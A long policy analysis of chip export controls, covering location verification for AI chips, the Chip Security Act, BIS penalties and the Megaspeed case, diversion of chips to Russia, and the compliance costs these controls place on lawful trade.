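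Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the chip's maximum possible distance. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has promoted location verification, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside a data center.

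Some systems estimate a chip's position from typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. This can narrow down the position more, but it is easier to fool. A smuggler with a fast private cable could make a chip in China reply sooner than it would over the ordinary internet, and so appear closer than it is, but this would not work against a limit based on the speed of light.

A thief with physical access to a chip might instead extract its key and use it to answer location checks from a computer in an approved country. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by tiny variations in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. The method matched chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

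Timed signals also work only on chips that are installed and connected, so a smuggler can reroute a crate of servers between the port and the data center without setting off an alarm. Regulators can partly close this gap by arranging a visit when a chip hasn't replied within a few months of delivery.

### What location checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software for timed signals would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, well below the $50 in the earlier example.

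The most cautious assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expect the checks to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But they find "significant shortcomings" that limit the value of any such system, and say other analysts have paid these too little attention.

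CSET considers timed signals and physical inspections the most workable methods, with inspectors following up leads from the signals. It ranks timed signals above video inspections, inventory software and returns by mail. Avellar and Grunewald, however, rate mailed returns as highly effective. CSET's preference for combining signals with inspections is easier to defend, since neither is reliable alone.

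If one chip in 1,000 failed to reply on a given day for an innocent reason, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, while BIS made only 1,840 end-use checks in all of fiscal year 2025. Someone would have to clear most alarms remotely, perhaps by giving the operator a few days to reconnect the chip, and send inspectors only for chips that still don't reply.

CSET's proposals also address who should carry the duty. Because a chip may change hands several times, CSET wants one body to know where each chip should be and to report when it isn't there. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. To avoid a conflict of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers. Only the maker can put the key and the software in the chip, but someone else can judge the results, and should, because the maker would be reporting on its own customers.

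### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His bill covered the two Commerce Control List entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text without dissent in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the amended text's main provisions and compares its deadlines with those of the 2025 bill.

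| Duty of the Commerce Department | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
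| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | As late as December 2030 |

The reporting duty would go well beyond what the EAR now require of chipmakers. A company would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, it still couldn't confirm that a chip was where it belonged. It would also have to report signs of tampering. Under current rules, a maker of analog chips that loses track of a shipment doesn't have to report it.

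The bill's duty to verify is looser than its reputation suggests. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Inspections, company attestations and timed signals all count, and Commerce would decide which of them exporters must use. It could therefore comply with the Act without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator can prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment make this a sensible objection, and Commerce could address it by requiring short-notice audits in its rule.

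Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act disagree over whether it would lead to remote shutdowns. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States secret access, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, and doesn't stop a chipmaker from building one.

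SIA, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors it, told MIT Technology Review in November that representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, adds that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

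Foster has an interest in the answer, so Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than his account. The company introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and on November 30, 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use it, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and the customer can use the software to show BIS which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

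After that, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but the objection that they are untested still has some force. The software has run mainly on the servers of customers who chose to install it, and a smuggler would not connect the chips. Nvidia has given neither a starting date for the new requirement nor a method for checking locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing, though Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

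The Act is close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4, 2026, that congressional negotiators had agreed to put it in the final version of the annual defense bill, together with two measures that restrict sales to China, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. She cited people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed little. As of December 5, Congress had neither released nor passed the final defense bill, so the deadlines could still differ from those in the March text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely.

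### Computing that Chinese companies rent

Even a perfect system for tracking chips' locations would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a chip in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, estimates in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that overseas cloud services supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

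Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required exporters anywhere in the world to get a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or about $23 million of chips at $30,000 each. BIS adds linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings.

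For chipmakers, the most important part of this rule is how BIS defines knowledge. An exporter must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew. A seller of AI chips can therefore be liable because it never asked, while it remains unsettled whether a seller of amplifiers can be.

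That presumption does not depend on the chip's price or secret key. BIS could apply a similar one to the top-priority chips for Russia, so that a maker whose distributor refused to say who bought a very large order would be presumed to know of the diversion. The order-size threshold would have to be high enough to exclude repair shops and small factories.

The rule also now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain companies tied to the United States. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license too, unless every party has approval in advance. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries had ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's AI chip importers, and called the region a "massive smuggling hub". Malaysia's imports also include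 chips for local data centers, so the licenses will delay many lawful buyers.

A third set of duties falls on the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Without them, a Chinese company could have a foreign designer order AI chips for it from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. Factories and packaging companies now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination, unless the designer has approved or authorized status. BIS also presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled, and now allows fewer ways to show otherwise. Designers based outside a list of trusted countries, which excludes Israel, can't get authorized status. These duties are practical because very few factories can make advanced AI chips, while many companies make simple amplifiers.

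McGuire considers the rule good but incomplete. It does not apply inside the United States, so a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may try to rent them in Virginia.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, is the best-known test of these checks. No court has found that it smuggled any. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies. The figure is unconfirmed.

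According to a New York Times account cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which BIS can do without a trial.

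Nvidia had its own doubts about Megaspeed much earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that servers with its chips often sat in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone set them up. He said Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, but "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Timed signals would have been useless for servers still in boxes, but a visitor with a list of serial numbers might have resolved the matter in a day.

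Teter added Megaspeed to Nvidia's private no-sale list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said he had learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024", so he knew of an inquiry for at least five months before Nvidia barred the customer. Nvidia's list doesn't bind other sellers, and Megaspeed did not appear on the Entity List, which alerts all of them, until 17 months later.

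At the hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips to China. In October an Nvidia spokesperson had called smuggling "a nonfactor" and put it at less than half a percent in recent court cases, which include only the diversion that prosecutors have found. Huang blamed the length of the supply chain and said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer". The makers of analog chips gave senators the same explanation in 2024, but it is less persuasive from Nvidia, which can write software to check a chip's location.

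Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying when he told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Huang replied that his statements were truthful and that Nvidia did not believe at the time that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Nvidia says it has still found no proof of diversion, and the Justice Department is investigating.

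In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he was confident that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. The EAR set a stricter standard than belief, since they also cover awareness of a high probability. Investigators would have to determine whether blocked inspections and a government inquiry gave Nvidia that awareness, which depends on who at the company knew what before June 2025.

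Lawmakers have had trouble establishing who was responsible for export compliance at Nvidia. They said Huang had portrayed Teter as the person in charge, while Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang. Because Huang had not told the board about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, it would be better for the officer to report directly to the board. The company's new board committee on export controls could receive those reports.

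## Whether stricter duties and larger fines reduce the flow

Nvidia created its compliance post after questions about Megaspeed, and Texas Instruments took up its trace requests only when a Senate hearing was approaching. Advocates of larger duties want companies to take such steps before a scandal, with fines to make sure they do. This approach will keep chips from barred buyers only if companies respond to the fines and the buyers can't easily replace what careful companies refuse to sell. There is fair evidence that chipmakers respond to specific demands, but less that they respond to fines. The evidence about buyers is thinner, and some of it is discouraging.

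### The maximum penalty and the charging record

Under the 2018 statute behind the EAR, BIS can fine a company up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 limit is adjusted for inflation and had reached $374,474 by June 2025. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

BIS can fine a company without proving knowledge, but it told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a knowing violation would probably bring a larger penalty. In December 2024 the subcommittee's staff reported that BIS had never charged a knowing violation on the ground that a company was aware of a "high probability" of a violation. This was already out of date, because the staff relied on what officials had told Congress in March and April. In August BIS had reached a $5.8 million settlement with a Pennsylvania company whose goods went to parties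 tied to China's hypersonic-missile, drone and military electronics programs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*, BIS invoked the high-probability standard in that case, even though the goods included EAR99 items.

In June 2025 BIS applied the standard to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a California company that makes power chips, which manage electricity in products such as laptops and phones. In 2019 the company sent about 1,650 samples and accessories from the United States to its own facility in China for Huawei, which BIS had just put on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor Incorporated*, the company's outside lawyers warned it in June 2019 not to give Huawei anything that came from or through the United States. The company never passed the warning on to its employees, who made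 11 more shipments. BIS charged those 11 as knowing violations and the four earlier ones as ordinary violations. The company paid $4.25 million for the 15 small shipments, about three-quarters of the maximum penalty.

A month later Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* describes this as the first significant corporate settlement based on the full definition of knowledge. Cadence had sold to the Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Crowell's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* reports 56 unlawful exports and says some employees in China hid the real recipient from the company's compliance staff.

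BIS did not allege that Cadence's one-person export-control office knew about the alias. But finance employees had noticed that the customer had no web presence or credit history, engineers had installed equipment at the university, and sales staff had written to the customer's employees at university email addresses. American law allows the government to combine what different employees know, according to NYU. The customer's written assurance that no barred user was involved did not protect Cadence.

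Chipmakers have similar facts spread across departments. One may receive a distributor's point-of-sale data while another checks credit and a third handles deliveries. Since the Cadence case, a maker that collects these records but never compares them faces more legal risk than it did in early 2024. A maker that never collects them may still face less risk, which is a good reason to require collection.

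### Whether BIS has fined a chipmaker over resale

BIS does not appear to have fined any chipmaker for chips that a distributor's customer resold to a barred buyer. The closest case is Integra Technologies, a California maker of transistors for radar and avionics. In December 2024, BIS fined it $3.3 million for 94 sales to eight Russian users through two distributors (BIS, 2024). Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said this was, to his knowledge, the first fine for an American component maker that had supplied high-priority goods to Russia through distributors (Euromaidan Press' *US tech company to pay $1.8 million for supplying potential military components* (2024)).

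Integra knew that the users were Russian, however. It missed a February 2023 rule change that required a license for its products, and it reported itself to BIS when it found out. The case is therefore a warning to companies that don't read new rules, but it provides little evidence about a maker whose chips reach Russia through a buyer it has never heard of.

BIS took a broader view of responsibility in January 2026, when it fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had arranged for a distributor to deliver flowmeters, voltage protectors and other equipment to a factory of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026), the case shows that a company can break the rules by causing a distributor to make an illegal transfer. That reasoning could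 reach a chipmaker that uses a distributor to supply a barred customer, but it would be much harder to apply to one that only sells stock to a distributor, because it hasn't arranged any particular resale.

The next table compares four penalties with the value of the goods. The maximum penalty for Integra assumes that each sale was small enough for the fixed sum to apply. The maximum for Bosch, the German industrial group, is twice the value of its sales. Both actual maximums could be higher.

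| Company and date | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as share of value | Approximate legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integra, December 2024 | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% | $34 million |
| Exyte, January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Over $5 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $118 million | $252 million | 213% | About the penalty imposed |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | $145 million |

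Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, received the second-largest penalty in BIS's history. It had shipped equipment to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary, on the theory that further assembly there made the machines Korean (Mondaq, 2026). BIS rejected the theory and required audits covering 2026 and 2027. BIS set the other three penalties at about half the value of the goods. It suspended $1.5 million of Integra's penalty because of the company's limited ability to pay, leaving $1.8 million, or 27 percent of the goods' value.

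### When a fine outweighs the profit

Suppose a chipmaker is considering a $10,000 order that may be bound for Russia. If its margin is 60 percent, the order would earn it $6,000. The share of such orders that BIS must penalize before the fines outweigh the profit is:

*Break-even share = profit ÷ fine = $6,000 ÷ $300,000 = 2 percent*

At the 2025 maximum, the share falls to 1.6 percent. But it rises quickly with the size of the order:

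| Order | Profit at 60% margin | Maximum fine in 2025 | Break-even share at the maximum | Fine at half the order's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $374,474 | 1.6% | $5,000 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $374,474 | 16% | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $600,000 | $2 million | 30% | $500,000 |

For orders above about $187,000, the maximum fine is twice the order's value, so the share of illegal sales that must be punished to cancel out the profit stays at 30 percent however large the order is. The maximum deters small illegal sales strongly and large ones much less. BIS set the Integra, Exyte and Bosch penalties at half the value of the orders. A fine at that level is smaller than the profit, so the seller would come out ahead even if punishment were certain.

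The result depends heavily on the assumed 60 percent margin. Bosch's settlement with the Justice Department required it to give up $3.6 million, which BIS counted toward the penalty. If that was Bosch's whole profit, its margin was 5 percent and the penalty was ten times its profit. Companies also pay lawyers, lose managers' time and risk losing the right to export, so they lose more from a case than the fine.

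The chance of punishment is probably far below 2 percent. Two percent of the 800,000 import transactions Ribakova counted for January to October 2023 would be 16,000. The Integra case, which covers almost the same months, accounts for 94. BIS has punished other sales, but far too few to reach 16,000. The rate is so low mainly because most of the sellers were foreign traders, whom BIS can rarely fine.

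Larger fines may not affect a chipmaker several sales away from Russia, because a maker that sold lawfully to a distributor and did not know what happened to the chips afterward ordinarily faces no penalty. For larger fines to influence it, Congress would have to give it a duty that it could breach by itself, such as answering trace requests.

Breaches of that kind are also easy to detect. An investigator who sends a trace request knows whether the company has replied, so the chance of discovery is close to 100 percent and a small fine can be enough. At $10,000 for each unanswered request, Texas Instruments would have owed more than $1 million for the requests it had left unanswered by July 2024. Searching its own sales records would almost certainly have cost less. Small fines can also work for missing audits or uncollected point-of-sale data, as long as an outside reviewer checks for them.

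### Whether companies respond to fines

The calculation assumes that a company weighs profit against risk. Most companies in the published cases seem not to have done this. Integra missed a rule change, and at Alpha and Omega, the people who packed the samples had not read the lawyers' advice.

BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes how a Bosch subsidiary sold motion and pressure sensors to Huawei for four years because of one mistaken email from a compliance employee in August 2020. When Bosch's American compliance staff sent a questionnaire that would probably have exposed the error, an executive asked to be excused, writing that the team was short of time during the chip shortage. Only one of Bosch's about 400,000 employees worked mainly on American export controls.

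In June 2023 a prospective supplier told the subsidiary that its chips could not go to Huawei, and pointed out that BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million two months earlier for selling to Huawei. The subsidiary's managing director decided that the supplier was unsuitable, and the sales continued until September 2024. One of the largest fines in BIS's history therefore did not deter a company that knew about it and was making the same kind of mistake.

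The supplier's behavior is more encouraging, because it was already using the Seagate fine to explain its terms to a customer. This suggests that at least one chip manufacturer had noticed the fine. The supplier might have refused to supply Huawei anyway, since the rule forbade it, but the fine gave its staff a concrete reason to cite.

BIS charged none of Bosch's 109 violations as knowing, despite several warnings from suppliers and colleagues. It charged Alpha and Omega, which made far fewer shipments, with 11 knowing violations. The lawyers' warning to Alpha and Omega was more explicit, which may explain the difference, but companies will find it hard to tell from these cases how many ignored warnings count as knowledge.

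Senate staff think that larger fines would work as they did against foreign bribery. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million for bribing officials abroad. The previous American record for foreign bribery was $44 million. Lawyers then advised their clients to strengthen their controls, and the staff say that many companies did. This is reasonable evidence that a very large fine can change what companies spend on compliance. It doesn't establish that bribery fell, so it is weaker evidence that larger fines would reduce the flow of chips to sanctioned destinations.

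Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that too many companies used to view export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had changed dramatically. His evidence was the rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals measure enforcement by BIS, which may or may not have made companies more careful. The comparison also starts from a year of unusually low penalties, since the Seagate penalty alone was $300 million in 2023.

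Most of the money from recent penalties comes from cases about China. YAC News, citing a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that BIS imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026, totaling $5.6 million. The Applied Materials penalty was 45 times as large as the six combined. The Justice Department also disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, its unit for Russian sanctions and export cases, in February 2025. A maker of analog chips that followed these announcements could reasonably conclude that the risk of severe penalties had become very high for selling equipment to SMIC but not for diversion to Russia.

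None of the four chipmakers that the Senate examined had paid a fine over Russia when they began changing their programs. They acted after BIS sent them customs data and the subcommittee called them to testify. This is better evidence that specific requests and public scrutiny work than that fines do, though all four knew that BIS could punish them for ignoring the data.

### The suits by Ukrainian civilians

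Courts could make careless selling more expensive without any new rule. Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*, reports that Ukrainian plaintiffs sued in a Dallas state court in December 2025 and that the companies moved the cases to federal court two months later. The plaintiffs are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than BIS has ever imposed in fines over chips in Russian weapons.

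In May 2026 Intel's lawyer argued that federal export rules leave no room for a Texas negligence claim. Judge Sidney Fitzwater disagreed on July 1, but he dismissed the suits because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies caused their injuries. Curriden (2026) reported in *Judge* that the plaintiffs had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the attacks and that the harm would not have happened without it.

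The judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. In August the companies asked him to dismiss the amended complaint, saying it had the same defects (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*). At the November hearing he still seemed doubtful that the companies owed the plaintiffs a duty.

The plaintiffs have a hard case to prove. A missile that explodes may leave few traceable chips. Even if investigators found a Texas Instruments processor in the wreckage, the company could argue that Russia would otherwise have used another company's processor. Policymakers face the same difficulty in estimating how many weapons a chipmaker's caution would prevent. The companies also say the plaintiffs missed a two-year deadline, and the plaintiffs reply that Texas courts suspend such deadlines in wartime (Curriden).

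The July ruling still allows plaintiffs with better evidence of causation to sue under state negligence law. Other Ukrainians have already sued Ubiquiti, a networking company, in New York over equipment that allegedly supported Russian battlefield communications (Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*). For now, the chance of a large judgment against a chipmaker is too small and uncertain to guide everyday decisions about customers.

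### What Russia imports and what it pays

The KSE Institute estimated that Russia imported $1.04 billion a month of what it calls battlefield goods before the 2022 sanctions. Imports fell 46 percent, to $565 million a month, in the six months after the sanctions. From January to October 2023 they were $932 million a month, only 10 percent below the old level. The institute also gives a total of $8.8 billion for those ten months, or $880 million a month, so the remaining fall may have been closer to 15 percent.

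The change in routes was much larger. Applying the direct-shipment shares of countries with controls, 50.9 percent in 2021 and 5.7 percent in 2023, to the monthly totals gives a rough measure of how much trade moved elsewhere:

| | Before sanctions | January–October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from countries with controls | $529 million | $53 million | −$476 million |
| From everywhere else | $511 million | $879 million | +$368 million |
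| Total a month | $1,040 million | $932 million | −$108 million |

By this estimate, other routes had replaced about three-quarters of the lost direct trade in less than two years. The companies that stopped selling to Russia did what the law required, and some did more, but most of the goods still arrived. The three-quarters figure is approximate because the table covers bearings and radio parts as well as chips, and the totals and shares don't cover exactly the same period.

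The dollar figures probably understate what Russia lost, because traders charge for the extra risk and distance. If Russia was paying much higher prices, as the reports that Stout cited suggest, the $932 million bought fewer goods than the same sum before the war. How many fewer depends on the price premium:

| Assumed price premium | $932 million at pre-sanctions prices | Fall in quantity since before sanctions |
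|---|---|---|
| None | $932 million | 10% |
| 25% | $746 million | 28% |
| 50% | $621 million | 40% |
| 100% | $466 million | 55% |

A 50 percent premium would turn a modest setback into a serious one. But the premium would differ by product, and customs values may include false prices meant to hide the goods or move money, so an average premium may be misleading.

Higher prices also do less damage to weapons production than to ordinary industry. The Geran-4 drone from August 2026 contained at least 98 foreign parts. If those parts normally cost $5 each, doubling the price would add at least $490 to the cost of the drone. A factory supplying an army would readily pay that, while a Russian maker of washing machines might not. A price premium is therefore good evidence that the controls hinder Russian buyers, but weak evidence that they leave Russia short of weapons.

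Researchers can't reliably extend the import series to 2025 or 2026 because Russian customs records have become too incomplete. The Commerce Department's figures for Hong Kong and mainland China suggest a further decline in early 2024. But the chips made in 2026 and found in Russian drones that summer show that new parts still reach Russia within months. Neither kind of evidence gives Russia's total imports, and the drones can't show whether Russia had to work harder or pay more for the parts than it did in 2023.

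### Who can take credit for a decline

Chipmakers might have caused part of the decline in shipments in early 2024, when BIS gave four of them customs data and they cut off the suspicious buyers they found. But President Biden had authorized sanctions in December 2023 on foreign banks that handled trade for Russia's war industries, and in March 2024 BIS began sending companies its list of foreign suppliers. BIS was also still adding traders to the Entity List. Because these measures overlapped, the decline doesn't show how much each one contributed.

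Brand-level records could help separate the possible causes of the decline. If chipmakers' own checks caused it, shipments of Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and AMD chips should have fallen more than those of makers that BIS had not contacted. If banks caused it, shipments of goods that no chipmaker sells, such as bearings, should have fallen about as much as chips. The available totals for Hong Kong and mainland China combine all of these shipments.

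India offers the best evidence that pressure on banks works. Its electronics sales to Russia had surged, but they collapsed in September 2024, two months after the United States reportedly warned Indian banks. American chipmakers had made no comparable change that summer. Better distributor audits can't explain such a fast fall, since an auditor usually visits once a year. This evidence covers one country and one short-lived route, but it suggests that a bank's refusal can stop a trade that chipmakers have not stopped.

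BIS has used the Entity List much less since then. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it added 143 names in 2025, the last in October, and none in the first half of 2026. The next additions were seven companies listed in November 2026 over AI chips. If listings had been holding back the trade with Russia, the long gap should have made smuggling easier. The new parts in this year's drones are consistent with this, but they would also turn up if listings had never made much difference.

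By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2, Russia's older attack drone. In the newer, faster models, American companies had made 76 of the 98 foreign parts in the Geran-4 and 81 of the 115 in the Geran-5. Russia has evidently replaced many Western parts in the simpler drone but not in the faster ones, perhaps because the Chinese versions are not good enough or because American chips have remained easy to buy.

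Stopping an American chip may therefore change the brand of chip in the older drone without reducing the number of drones built. A shortage could seriously hurt production of the newer drones, and chipmakers' checks are most valuable for the chips those drones use. But a fall in American chips in Russian weapons would not by itself prove that Russia had fewer weapons.

A simple estimate combines what chipmakers can catch with what traders can replace. Suppose half of the diverted orders pass through customers that a maker or its distributors can see, and new duties stop 40 percent of those. The duties would then stop 20 percent of all diverted orders. The final effect depends on how many of those orders the traders manage to place again:

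| Share of stopped orders that traders replace | Fall in chips reaching barred buyers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 10% |
| Three-quarters | 5% |
| All | 0% |

The three-quarters figure in the table matches the estimate for 2021 to 2023, when Russia had a year and a half to find new suppliers for goods it could no longer buy directly. Traders can replace orders more easily when only one chipmaker tightens its checks, so a duty on all chipmakers, backed by small but certain fines, should reduce the flow more than a very large fine on one of them. Even then, the flow might fall by only 10 percent.

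## The cost to lawful trade and allied supply chains

A 10 percent cut in the chips reaching barred buyers might justify a small burden on lawful trade, but probably not a large one. Most of the companies that would bear this burden have never dealt with a smuggler. They include customers who would wait longer for orders, have to reveal their own buyers, or lose their supplier.

### What chipmakers would pay

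Two industry surveys from 2026 measured the burden of US export controls, but they dealt mostly with waiting for licenses, not checking customers. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* covers 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors. Nearly all had full-time export compliance staff. Forty percent had hired consultants or lawyers to help them obtain licenses, and 35 percent listed legal and consulting fees among the costs of delay. Trade associations recruited the companies, and 94 percent had more than 500 employees. The survey is therefore fair evidence that large chipmakers have compliance staff who could take on new duties, but weak evidence about small chipmakers.

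The other survey covered the Affiliates Rule, which would make exporters research who owns their customers. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported for the US-China Business Council that 85 percent of companies expected a severe or moderate effect if BIS reinstated the rule. That effect includes both the cost of the research and the loss of sales to newly barred customers, and the lost sales are probably larger.

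GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) drew on interviews with four chip companies and two trade associations about the rules for advanced chips. According to MeriTalk, companies responded by hiring lawyers, redesigning chips so they could keep exporting them and, in some cases, dropping partners who might break the rules.

The cost of new staff and software would fall hardest on small chipmakers. Suppose a duty to check distributors' customers required two specialists and a database that together cost $500,000 a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but less than 0.004 percent for one with sales of $15 billion. Large companies could also afford audits. If each audit cost $50,000, Intel would pay $2 million a year to audit its 40 or so distributors, and Texas Instruments would pay $400,000 to audit its eight.

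Refused sales can cost far more than audits. Analog Devices blocked $66 million of orders in fiscal 2023, about half a percent of its revenue. At a 60 percent margin, the company gave up about $40 million in profit, less whatever it earned by selling the same chips to someone else. No rule required it to refuse most of those orders, so at least one large chipmaker considered the cost bearable.

### Customers who have done nothing wrong

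A start-up that makes medical sensors may look like a front company because it has no sales history, no website and a rented office. Most screening alerts probably concern honest buyers like this one. A reviewer might need little time to clear an alert, but the customer could wait days while it finds its registration papers and answers questions. A delay in shipping even a 50-cent chip can keep a factory from finishing a $500 product.

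Customers also have reasons not to name their own buyers. A contract manufacturer may have promised a brand to keep an unreleased product secret. Distributors worry that a chipmaker that knows their customers could sell to those customers directly. Texas Instruments has already moved most of its sales from distributors to direct orders, so the worry is reasonable. A rule could require chipmakers to share point-of-sale data only with their compliance staff, not their sales staff.

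Independent brokers would lose the most business, and some of their customers have no other supplier. When chips ran short in 2021, manufacturers bought from brokers because authorized distributors had no stock. Hospitals and airlines need brokers for parts that chipmakers stopped producing years ago. If every chipmaker copied Analog Devices' ban on sales to brokers, these buyers would pay more or turn to less careful sellers, who are more likely to sell counterfeits. Requiring chipmakers to check brokers would cost these buyers less than a ban.

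Sellers may stop supplying honest buyers in China and the transit countries because it is hard to tell them from dishonest ones. In a 2025 survey, 62 percent of companies called due diligence in China their top compliance challenge, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls Survey Shows* (2025).

### What happened when banks faced larger fines

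Banks call this de-risking, which the US Treasury defines as indiscriminately ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of judging each one's risk, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*. Advocates of larger duties use banks as their model, so the banks' experience is a good warning of what could go wrong.

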